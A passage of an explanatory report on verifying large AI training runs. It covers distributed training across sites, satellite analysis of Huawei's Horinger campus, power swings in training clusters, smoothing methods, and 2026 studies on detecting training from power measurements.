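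However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. In a follow-up, *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and colleagues exchanged the parameters in parts while training continued. In tests on models with billions of parameters, this reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 with similar quality. In *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025), Charles and colleagues found that the method's results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, in tests on models with up to 10 billion parameters.

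The developer Prime Intellect tried a related method over the public internet. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 machines on three continents. The machines spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing and lost the rest to communication and other interruptions, a modest loss for such poor connections. But they had at most 112 GPUs in total, and a frontier run uses about a thousand times as many. The results make low-communication training at frontier scale plausible, but they don't show that it would produce an equally good model.

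Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because sites with slow links can generate the model's attempts at tasks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that post-training, the stage that includes most reinforcement learning, is growing quickly and doesn't need large amounts of computing in one place.

### Looking for a group of sites

If Microsoft's network works as described, its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together formed a larger cluster than Colossus 2 in the summer of 2026. Atlanta had 769,000 H100-equivalents and Wisconsin had 446,000, for a total of about 1.2 million, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2. An observer who assumed that each training run fits on one campus would have ranked Colossus 2 well ahead of either Fairwater site. The two Fairwater sites are also too far apart to appear in a single satellite image.

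The same problem affects treaty verification and threats to disable data centers. Baker and colleagues say verifiers would have to look for large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. A state that disabled one campus might also fail to stop a rival's training run. If a run used both Fairwater sites and lost Wisconsin, it would halt in the middle of a step, but the developer could restart it in Atlanta from a saved copy, with about 63 percent of the original computing capacity.

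## Huawei Horinger: a mixed cloud and AI campus in China

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus in the Horinger New Area, a development zone in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. It has disclosed much less about the campus than Microsoft has about Fairwater, where Microsoft has publicly explained what most of the buildings are for. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) described a cloud project of 398 hectares with room for over a million servers, and mentioned AI only as one of several technologies that would benefit. Analysts have since concluded from satellite images that Huawei built some of the halls for AI and others for less demanding work.

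### Three zones with different cooling

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land for the campus's West, North and South zones at the same time, after a ceremony on October 8, 2023. Cottier and Bye (2026) observed in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that all three zones now have nearly identical three-story buildings. In an image from August 18, 2026, two South zone buildings have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. One North zone building has three towers and several small chillers, and the analysts couldn't make out any cooling equipment on another. They concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

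Cooling is unusually informative at Horinger because the zones have the same weather, the same operator and almost the same buildings. When an analyst compares a hall in Indiana with one in Tennessee, a difference in cooling may reflect the weather, the operator's habits or the building's design.

Amazon cools its AI chips at New Carlisle with outside air, so the lack of outdoor cooling equipment there wasn't evidence against AI. By contrast, Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) calls for full liquid cooling instead of air in AI data centers, where it puts the power of a cabinet at 70 kilowatts or more, up from 10. It also says Huawei already had such data centers in Inner Mongolia. It doesn't name the site, but Horinger is an obvious candidate.

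The North zone might be unfinished. Cottier and Bye note that its cooling units hadn't changed for at least six months, but Building 4, in the South zone, suggests that this may not be long enough to rule out further construction. In February 2025, Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. Epoch AI noted the added towers in March 2026 and judged in May that the building was running. An analyst who counted towers in the spring of 2025 could have mistaken an AI hall for an ordinary one.

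A North zone hall could also hold a modest number of accelerators. If it used about 4.2 megawatts, a tenth as much as Building 1 in the West zone, it could run about 2,800 of Huawei's AI chips at the roughly 1,500 watts per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the campus. That is enough to serve many users but far too few for a frontier training run.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because a supercomputer for weather forecasting would also need dense cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore use Huawei's documentation as well, which indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The cooling and the documentation are good evidence of which halls hold large numbers of accelerators, but they don't show whether those halls are used for training or inference. The AI halls may also be part of Huawei's cloud business, since Huawei Cloud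 rents out AI computing.

### Signs that a hall is running

Epoch AI expects a running building to look finished from outside, with its cooling, generators and parking in place. But a building can look nearly finished long before it starts running. The paving and landscaping around Building 4 were mostly complete on June 8, 2025, about 11 months before Epoch AI judged that the building was running.

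Moving fans are better evidence. Epoch AI dated the start of Building 1 to June 11, 2025, because some of its cooling tower fans showed colored smears, as at Meta's Eagle Mountain site. It used the same sign for Buildings 4 and 5 in 2026. The smears show that the fans had power when the satellite passed over, but testing the cooling system would also produce them.

Water vapor is a sign that the towers are getting rid of heat. Evaporative towers blow out warm, damp air, and in cold weather some of the moisture condenses into a visible plume. In early March 2026, Epoch AI saw what looked like vapor above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. A missing plume would be weaker evidence of inactive towers in July, when warm air can absorb the moisture without forming a cloud.

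By May 12, fans were moving at Building 4 and cars were parked out front. The cars are weak evidence on their own, because builders also drive to work, but they support the other signs once the construction equipment has gone.

Epoch AI dates a hall's start to the first image in which it saw enough signs of operation, so the hall may have started earlier. For example, Building 5 was unfinished on May 12 and running on August 18, so it may have started up to about three months before the August image.

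The best evidence on Building 2 was a local government announcement that it had passed a completion filing around September 23. Images had shown the building structurally complete in June 2026, with some construction equipment still around it. Epoch AI allows three months after the filing for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in late December.

None of these signs shows how busy the computers are, since a half-loaded hall also needs its fans. This matters in China because the country's computing centers used less than 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average, according to an estimate by the internet company Tencent reported in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

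### From cooling towers to 81,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's entry for the site gives these estimates:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | 1, 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 17, 2028 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

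The power figures start from Epoch AI's cooling model, which gives a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. The model's figure falls between the two, which gives it some support, although the generators are the weaker check, as the Fairwater case showed.

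Epoch AI then multiplies the capacity by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area. For the four buildings this gives

286 megawatts × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

which is almost exactly the December projection. This is a shaky assumption, because the New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages, and Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier than the average. If every rack in the three running buildings were full, the August estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. At 50 percent occupancy it would fall to about 53,000.

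The type of chip is also an inference. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed four months between sale and deployment, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. From Huawei's disclosures, they rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence), so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000. That many 910Cs is at least possible, since it is about 11 percent of the number they estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Their 90 percent interval for the total is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

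Official statistics allow another rough comparison. ABC Color cites documents that put the New Area's AI computing power at 146,000 petaflops, or 1.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit precision for Huawei's campus alone, which is more than that total. The figures are compatible if the authorities count 16-bit operations, which chips typically perform about half as fast. Huawei would then have about 55 percent of the area's AI computing power, which seems plausible for one of the largest AI data centers in China. However, the official figure may also predate Building 5.

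Cottier's full report for Epoch AI, published on November 6, 2026, compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the report's main result, that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger's power is 170 megawatts, about 18 percent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt, so an observer who compared the sites only by cooling equipment or electricity would overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

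### A size test

A site can be much smaller than Colossus 2 and still be large enough for a frontier training run. A rough test is to calculate how long the run would take:

duration = operations in the run ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction achieved)

For the size of the run, take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Grok 4. Chips in a large run spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 30 percent of their peak rate. At Horinger's peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, the run would take

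5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.3) ≈ 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 120 days. That may be too optimistic, because the 910C has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers common in frontier training. A developer would probably use 16-bit numbers for most of the work. At half the rate, the run would take about 240 days.

An eight-month training run would be long but not impossible. The uncertainty about the number of chips affects the estimated length as much as the numerical precision does. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's interval, the run would take about 270 days at the 8-bit rate and 540 days at half that rate. At the high end, it would take about 70 and 140 days, respectively.

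The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same run. The three operating buildings are in two zones, which may not be networked together. Building 5 has about half the capacity, so on its own it would need about 240 days at the 8-bit rate. Huawei Cloud says its planned larger systems can support clusters of 500,000 to a million chips, but this product claim doesn't show how Huawei has connected the halls at Horinger.

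There is some evidence that Chinese chips can handle large training runs, though it is self-reported. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Horinger has about twice as many chips, but they may be of a different type.

The test shows only what the site could do. A site used entirely to answer chatbot queries would pass just as easily with the same chips. The test is more useful for ruling sites out. In June 2025, with only Building 1 running, Horinger would have needed more than 500 days for a training run of Grok 4's size, even at the 8-bit rate.

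The result also depends on which developer's decisive run the observer is looking for. A run five times as large as Grok 4's would take about 600 days on the chips Horinger had in August 2026, so the site probably couldn't keep up with the largest American runs for long. But a Chinese developer's next leading model might need much less computing. A run a tenth the size of Grok 4's would take 12 to 24 days, and an observer who checked the site every few months could miss it.

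### Who uses the campus

Epoch AI lists Huawei as the owner of Horinger's chips but doesn't name a user. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users and applications. As at other sites, a large AI developer could still be using the campus even though no user is named.

Huawei Cloud's business suggests how Horinger might be used. By September 2025 its AI computing service had 1,805 customers worldwide, up from 321 in 2024. Huawei Cloud sells inference, which Qihoo 360 uses for its search product, and tools for training. Huawei also develops its own Pangu models. If many of these customers use Horinger, Huawei would struggle to clear the whole site for a training run of four to eight months, but it could more easily set aside one building.

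Local officials say more than 80 percent of the New Area's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away. This is only weak evidence of inference, because capacity rented by a Beijing developer for training would also count as serving Beijing.

Two other sites in Inner Mongolia show how much a statement about a site's use can add to the evidence. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, also from Ascend 910Cs. The user is "possibly" ByteDance, and the operator has said that the campus handles training-related requests. The operator's statement is better evidence of training than anything public about Horinger, although it doesn't show how much of the campus is used for training.

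The developer DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly plans to use a data center it is building in the region for inference. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips there and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to install the same type of chip in Building 6 at Horinger, but the chip type wouldn't show what the building is used for.

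## Power swings at large training clusters

Satellite images and documents can show that a hall at Horinger is running, but not whether it is training a model. The hall's power draw could show more, because a chip's power use changes with its work. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators speed up and slow down together, and a data center's total draw can rise and fall by tens of megawatts within seconds. Because these swings can damage the grid, operators try to remove them. How much an observer could learn depends on how much of the swings remains and where the observer measures them.

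### Why thousands of chips swing together

Each step of synchronous training has a computing phase and an exchange phase. A chip draws close to its rated power while it computes. While it waits for gradients from other chips, its power can fall almost to idle, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Training software overlaps the two phases where it can, but some waiting usually remains at the end of a step.

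Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, and each draws 300 watts less during the exchange than during computing. If they all do this at the same moment, the cluster's power drops by

100,000 × 300 watts = 30 megawatts

If every chip follows its own timing instead, most of the rises and falls cancel. The typical fluctuation then grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

√100,000 × 300 watts ≈ 95 kilowatts

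The chips are the same in both cases, but the swing is about 300 times smaller in the second. Large training runs are much closer to the first. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and other Meta engineers, 2026) reports that the power peaks of different chips and racks are milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. These offsets blur the edges of a one-second cycle but don't remove it.

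The swing also depends on how many chips work on the same job. If the 100,000 chips ran ten separate jobs of equal size, each job would swing by 3 megawatts, and the total would typically move by about √10 × 3, or 9.5 megawatts. A large swing with a single rhythm is therefore evidence of one large job, and photographs and chip counts can't provide that evidence.

Power drops are larger when developers save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, which they do regularly. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, recorded the power of one server with eight Nvidia H100s during the pretraining of a model with 7 billion parameters. The chips averaged over 600 watts each while training and just over 100 watts while saving a checkpoint. The same drop across 100,000 chips would be about 50 megawatts. Morrison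 and colleagues have since made their checkpointing faster, and a frontier developer has even more reason to do so because leaving its chips idle costs more.

When a training run begins, all its chips go from idle to nearly full power, and when one machine fails, the others soon go idle. These swings are less frequent than those from the cycle of training steps, but they are harder to hide because they last longer.

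### Steady by the hour, unsteady by the second

Engineers who call training a "stable" load usually mean that it is stable over hours. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a training run at that timescale to a large, fairly constant industrial load, because the chips work near full power for days or months. Within seconds, however, the site's power can fall to 20 to 25 percent of its maximum and recover.

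Inference tends to produce smaller power swings than training. Its load follows users through the day and the week, but their requests arrive at random, so the second-by-second variations of different servers mostly cancel. Operators also split inference into smaller synchronized groups, which further reduces the swings, according to Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of clusters in cloud data centers by Pratyush Patel and colleagues. Training clusters peaked within about 3 percent of their power limit because their servers peaked together, while inference clusters stayed about 21 percent below theirs.

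New measurements support the claim about power swings over seconds. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies recorded power every 0.1 seconds on up to 64 H100s. When they fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further), power rose and fell as the chips alternated between computing and exchanging data. The fluctuation grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when chips work in step. If the servers' timing had been independent, eight times as many servers would have raised it less than threefold.

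The part about hours is less reliable. Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt data center with a mix of training jobs and a 1-megawatt inference data center. With 60 percent of the servers in use on average, the standard deviation of power was 40 percent of the mean at the training site and 28 percent at the inference site. Both sites had a daily cycle. Inference requests picked up after 9 a.m. and declined after 10 p.m., while researchers submitted more training jobs after 8 a.m., with peaks after 4 p.m. At 80 percent use, both cycles faded because most servers were busy around the clock.

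A daily cycle is therefore poor evidence that a site does inference. But the simulated training site ran thousands of small jobs a day, so it resembles a shared research cluster more than a campus devoted to one frontier run. There is no reason for a run that occupies its chips for months to slow down at night.

### Ways to flatten inference's daily cycle

An operator can also keep an inference site's power draw steady from hour to hour by filling quiet hours with non-urgent batch work, such as processing a customer's archive or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Albergotti describes a similar arrangement at Project Rainier, where chips reportedly served users by day and trained models in the evening. The site's hourly power could have stayed level as it switched between inference and training.

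Another way is to serve requests from other time zones. Suppose demand at a site follows a smooth daily wave, 30 megawatts above and below an average of 100. If half of the requests came from users eight hours away with the same habits, the two waves would partly cancel, and demand would vary by only 15 megawatts above and below the average. With users twelve hours away, the variation would disappear. The extra network delay would hardly matter, but rules on where data may go limit this kind of routing.

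The simulation by Vercellino and colleagues includes neither method, so it doesn't show how much they flatten the load in practice. Either method, or heavy use alone, could explain a level load at an inference site. In the same laboratory's tests, a server with four H100s drew about 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second and little more when requests came faster.

### How large the measured systems were

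Much of the public evidence comes from small systems. An early example, *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), covers a single server. The server's chips were busy 93 percent of the time on average during training, but its median draw was 7.9 kilowatts, against a rated maximum of 10.2. Multiplying the number of servers by their rated power would have overestimated the load by almost 30 percent.

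| Source | System | Main finding | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* | One server | Median draw 77 percent of rated maximum | No view of a cluster |
| Morrison and colleagues | One server of a larger run | From over 600 to just over 100 watts per chip during saves | Covers only the GPUs' power |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Up to 64 H100s | Fluctuations grow in proportion to servers | Whole-site profiles are simulated |
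| Choukse and colleagues | Production training job on H100 racks | Swings mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second | Size of job undisclosed |
| Ardestani and colleagues | Meta site with 83,000 GB200s | Smoothing removed training pulses | No figure for what remained |

The two largest systems matter most here, and their operators chose what to publish about them. Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a real training job, but Vercellino and colleagues complain that it lasts only a few minutes and uses a relative scale instead of megawatts. Choukse and colleagues say that power swings at a single data center can reach tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

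Meta's 150-megawatt site has five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. It is one of the company's traditional data centers, where the building supplies no liquid cooling. Like New Carlisle, it houses a large AI cluster with ordinary building cooling. Ardestani and colleagues note that the cluster can be used for either training or inference. They planned its power supply around pretraining, the long first stage of training, because it makes the heaviest demands.

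### Why the swings trouble grid operators

Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. Nvidia warns that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. If demand drops suddenly, they have surplus energy that the grid can't use.

A repeating swing can do more damage than a single one of the same size, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small pushes add up. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges:

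- Below about 1 cycle per second, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other over long transmission lines.
- Between about 1 and 2.5, generators in the same or neighboring plants can do so.
- From about 7 to over 100, the shafts of turbines can twist back and forth, which may eventually break them.

The training job they recorded varied mostly in the first two ranges. For comparison, they describe a faulty generating unit in Florida that caused a swing of about 200 megawatts in January 2019. The resulting oscillation grew quickly and stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. It did no serious harm, but the largest training jobs could cause larger swings.

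Krajacic and colleagues calculate how such a load acts on a grid. They treat it as a square wave, with power jumping back and forth between a high and a low level. Mathematically, a square wave is a sum of smooth waves at multiples of its basic frequency. If the two levels last equally long, only the odd multiples occur, and the wave at multiple *h* has the amplitude

*A* = 4*P* ÷ (*h*π)

where *P* is half the distance between the levels. A 30-megawatt swing that repeats every five seconds has a *P* of 15 megawatts. It pushes the grid with an amplitude of about 19 megawatts at 0.2 cycles per second, 6.4 at 0.6, and 3.8 at 1.0. The grid amplifies each of these differently, so a cluster with a harmless basic rhythm can still set off an oscillation at three or five times that frequency.

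The same training run could therefore leave a strong trace in one place and a faint one in another. In the researchers' equations, two data centers on one grid can also reinforce each other's oscillations or partly cancel them. They tested their method on simulated grids, not on records from a real one. Mughees and colleagues report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in a May 2026 alert, listed AI training alongside electric arc furnaces among the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations.

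### How operators smooth the load

Stabilizing the load on the utility was one of the problems Microsoft had to solve to run its largest supercomputers, according to the company's blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025). A utility may limit how fast a site's power draw can rise or fall, how much it can change within a short time, and how much of its variation can occur at critical frequencies. A site that strays too far from its planned consumption may have to pay penalties or cut its load. Operators therefore have good reasons other than secrecy to smooth their power draw.

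Software can reduce power swings without new hardware by keeping chips busy while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which monitors each chip's activity and starts extra matrix multiplications when that activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but checking every chip each millisecond took considerable time on other processors. The extra calculations also waste energy unless they are useful.

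Meta's monitoring was too slow for this approach, so its engineers wrote a program that runs continuously. It sends a stream of pointless calculations to each chip and times them. If they take longer than usual, the training job is probably using the chip, and the program backs off. It can keep a GB200 at nearly 800 watts and slows training by less than 3 percent. In a test on a site-wide training cluster, Ardestani and colleagues found that the program "completely mitigated" the training-related pulses.

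That is strong evidence that smoothing works at large scale, but the claim rests on one chart. The text gives no figure for the remaining swing, which someone trying to detect the run would need. Meta's chips had a power limit of 1,020 watts each. If they dropped from that limit to 800 watts during each exchange, power would still swing by 220 watts per chip, or about 18 megawatts across 83,000 chips. The actual swing may be much smaller, since chips often draw less than their limit while training.

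Chip makers have begun to build power smoothing into their hardware. On Nvidia's GB200, an operator can set a minimum power, the speed at which power may rise or fall, and how long the chip holds the minimum after its work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 percent of rated power on their recorded training job and found that the job would use 10.5 percent more energy. Power could still swing between 90 and 100 percent of the rating, which is 12 megawatts for 100,000 chips rated at 1,200 watts each. Brief peaks above the rating widen the range to at least 20 percent, so a 100-megawatt job could not meet a 10-megawatt limit this way.

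Batteries or capacitors in the racks avoid most of that waste by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they compute. They handle fast cycles more easily than slow ones. If a chip swings by 300 watts and spends half of each second in either state, the storage has to supply 150 watts for half a second, or about 75 joules. To cover a checkpoint that lowered the chip's power by 500 watts for 30 seconds, the storage would need about 15,000 joules, 200 times as much. For this reason, Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage for the regular cycle with controls on the chips for starts and stops, though they only simulated the storage.

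Larger batteries can serve the whole site, like the one at Colossus 2. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding them at future, larger deployments.

These methods act at different points between the chip and the grid, which determines who can still measure the swing:

| Method | Where it evens out the load | Where the full swing remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations | In the chip | Nowhere |
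| Minimum power setting | In the chip | Nowhere |
| Rack storage | At the rack's power supply | Between the storage and the chips |
| Site battery | Near the grid connection | In the halls and racks |

A treaty inspector with a meter in every hall could see the full swing at a site that relied on one large battery. At a site that used filler calculations, meters in every hall or even on every rack would show only the part of the swing that the filler didn't smooth out. Power meters also couldn't distinguish the filler from useful calculations, because both turn the power they use into heat. Identifying filler might otherwise help reveal training, since an operator has little reason to waste power this way during inference.

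### Who could measure what is left

Satellites pass over far too rarely to follow these swings, even without smoothing. The water and metal in a cooling system also store too much heat for their temperature to follow a one-second cycle. Repeated thermal images might show that a site is busier by day than by night, but cooling equipment also works harder when the air is warmer, and a training site with many small jobs can have a daily cycle too.

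Hourly electricity data have a similar limitation. Each figure averages over 3,600 one-second steps, so it can't show whether power swung or stayed level within them. Published demand figures also tend to cover whole regions, where a single site is a small part of the total. Utilities have better data on their own customers, but they commonly compare planned and actual consumption at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Those intervals are short enough to show whether a site's load follows a daily cycle, but far too long to show the cycle of training steps.

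A meter has to take more than six readings a second to follow a swing that repeats three times a second. Even the operator's own equipment may not sample that fast. At Meta's site, the racks' power supplies average their readings over one second and log the result every few seconds. Averaging over one second turns a swing that repeats exactly once a second into a flat line. A treaty that required "power meters" without specifying a sampling rate could therefore produce data that lack the most informative signal.

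Slower meters can also detect a failed run. If a 100-megawatt job stopped and the site reduced its power by one megawatt a second, the drop would take 100 seconds, and a five-minute reading would show it. The stop could stay hidden for longer only if the chips kept drawing power without doing useful work. But a failed run is not the only cause of a sudden drop. After a fault on a transmission line in July 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia moved about 1.5 gigawatts of load to their backup supplies. In July 2026 a similar fault led them to move about 3.9 gigawatts, which briefly raised the frequency of the eastern US grid from 60 to about 60.09 cycles per second. Mughees and colleagues attribute both drops to the sites' protective equipment. The computers could keep running on backup power, whether or not they were training a model.

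Grid operators also have much faster instruments called synchrophasors, which measure voltage and current many times a second at points across a grid. Their clocks are synchronized, so engineers can compare the readings and trace an oscillation towards its source. Nvidia says sudden changes in a data center's power can reach other customers as spikes or dips in voltage. A foreign government might therefore learn something from a voltage recorder on an ordinary connection nearby, without access to the site's meter. It would still have to separate the data center's effect from that of every other load in the area. Mughees and colleagues warn that even grid operators generally can't tell which of several neighboring facilities contributes most to an oscillation.

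Mughees and colleagues describe a 2025 investigation in which the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in Northern Virginia to a single data center campus, although the affected substations served several. The oscillation began one night with voltage flicker at three substations and lasted nearly two hours. Synchrophasors over a wide area recorded it.

This shows that grid measurements can locate an oscillating data center, but a training run does not seem to have caused the oscillation. The frequency matches the speed at which backup power supplies and similar equipment adjust their voltage. The oscillation also started shortly after four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output, which weakened the local grid. Mughees and colleagues conclude that the campus's power electronics were interacting badly with the weakened grid.

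An analyst could easily have mistaken the signal for training. Its frequency of 14.7 cycles per second is well above the range in which Choukse and colleagues' job mostly varied, but that alone would not have ruled training out, because Krajacic and colleagues cite faster ripples of 5 to 30 cycles per second during the computing phase of some training jobs. Dominion's investigators also knew the local network and which campuses each substation served, and a foreign observer might know neither.

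## Tests of detecting training from power measurements

Researchers have begun to test how reliably a computer program can recognize training from power measurements, and three studies from 2026 cover increasing distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's own software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped to a chip's supply cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility.

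All three methods need access to the hardware or the facility's power supply, so none of the results shows that an observer could recognize training remotely.

| Study | Source of the readings | Readings per second | Largest system | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Software on the GPU | 1 | Servers with up to 8 GPUs | 98.2 percent accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the GPU's supply cable | About 10 million | One GPU | 97 percent accuracy |
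| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Meter on the facility's supply | 20 (at least 2 needed) | Simulated facility | At least 96 percent of training runs detected |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some are accuracies, which depend on the mix of recordings in a test, and others are detection rates, which are calculated only from the recordings that contain training.

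### Readings from the chip's own software

Nvidia's GPUs report figures such as their power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these figures once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activities, such as scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

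They then built a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees (400 here), each of which classifies the readings through a series of yes-or-no tests. On runs not used to build it, the forest correctly labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training.

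That false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so a GPU that never trained a model would set off about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were spread evenly. The errors probably cluster in particular workloads, so some users would rarely set off an alarm and others would do so constantly. Requiring stronger evidence for an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

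The method worked well on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari left each of the nine GPU models out of the fitting in turn and tested the forest on it, and accuracy was over 99 percent every time. The fitting data needed a variety of chips, because forests fitted to a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

One reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second training cycle, but the forest also uses other clues, such as how a job fills the chip's memory. Whoever controls the computer can falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the counters from tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the necessary protections do not yet exist. Tampering is less of a problem for a cloud company watching its tenants, because the company usually controls the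 host computer and the tenant does not.

### A probe on one supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of falsified readings by measuring outside the chip. They put a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in a current's magnetic field, around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were taken during the training of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, 170 during inference with the same models, and 250 during 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

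The classifier first determines whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training". The most recognizable part of training was the update of the model's parameters, when the chip spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory and its current becomes quieter. The classifier was still about 95 percent accurate with only 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

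These results are weak evidence of what a meter on a whole facility could detect. Most of the power swing in a large cluster comes from GPUs waiting for gradients from one another, which a single GPU doesn't have to do. On a single Nvidia A100, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The probe also doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so the classifier works from fast ripples in the current, not from the slower rise and fall of power that a facility meter would record.

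The inference recordings also omit text generation, since the models only read prompts. Generating text, like adjusting the parameters, depends heavily on moving numbers to and from memory, so a classifier might confuse the two.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a single small model, including during text generation. He applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to windows in which the model was reading prompts. One flagged 2.4 percent of the windows as training. The other, which had learned from more kinds of training, flagged all of them. His sampling rate and filtering were different from theirs, so differences in equipment may partly explain the errors. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate in one setup may be much less accurate in another.

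Kimpson also tested a monitor that learns only from recordings of the work an operator has declared and flags anything unlike it. On his test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was generating text for only about half an hour and was otherwise idle.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work is undeclared, but that work may or may not be training. When the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor also depends on good reference recordings. When its references came from a single session, it flagged 29 percent of the text generation recorded on other days. With one faulty set of recordings, it raised no alarms and so missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to check that such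 a monitor responds to work they know to be training.

### Why training leaves a line in the power spectrum

Monitoring every chip at a frontier site would take a hundred thousand probes or more, whereas one meter could cover the facility's power supply. That meter would record only the site's total power draw, so a program would have to pick out the training run's repeating pattern from everything else running there.

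A *power spectrum* shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. If a training step lasts 1.1 seconds, the site's power draw rises and falls about 0.9 times a second, and much of the variation appears in the spectrum as a narrow peak, called a line, near that frequency. Inference software also works in steps, but it adds and removes users' requests at each one, so the steps keep changing and the variation spreads over a wide range of frequencies.

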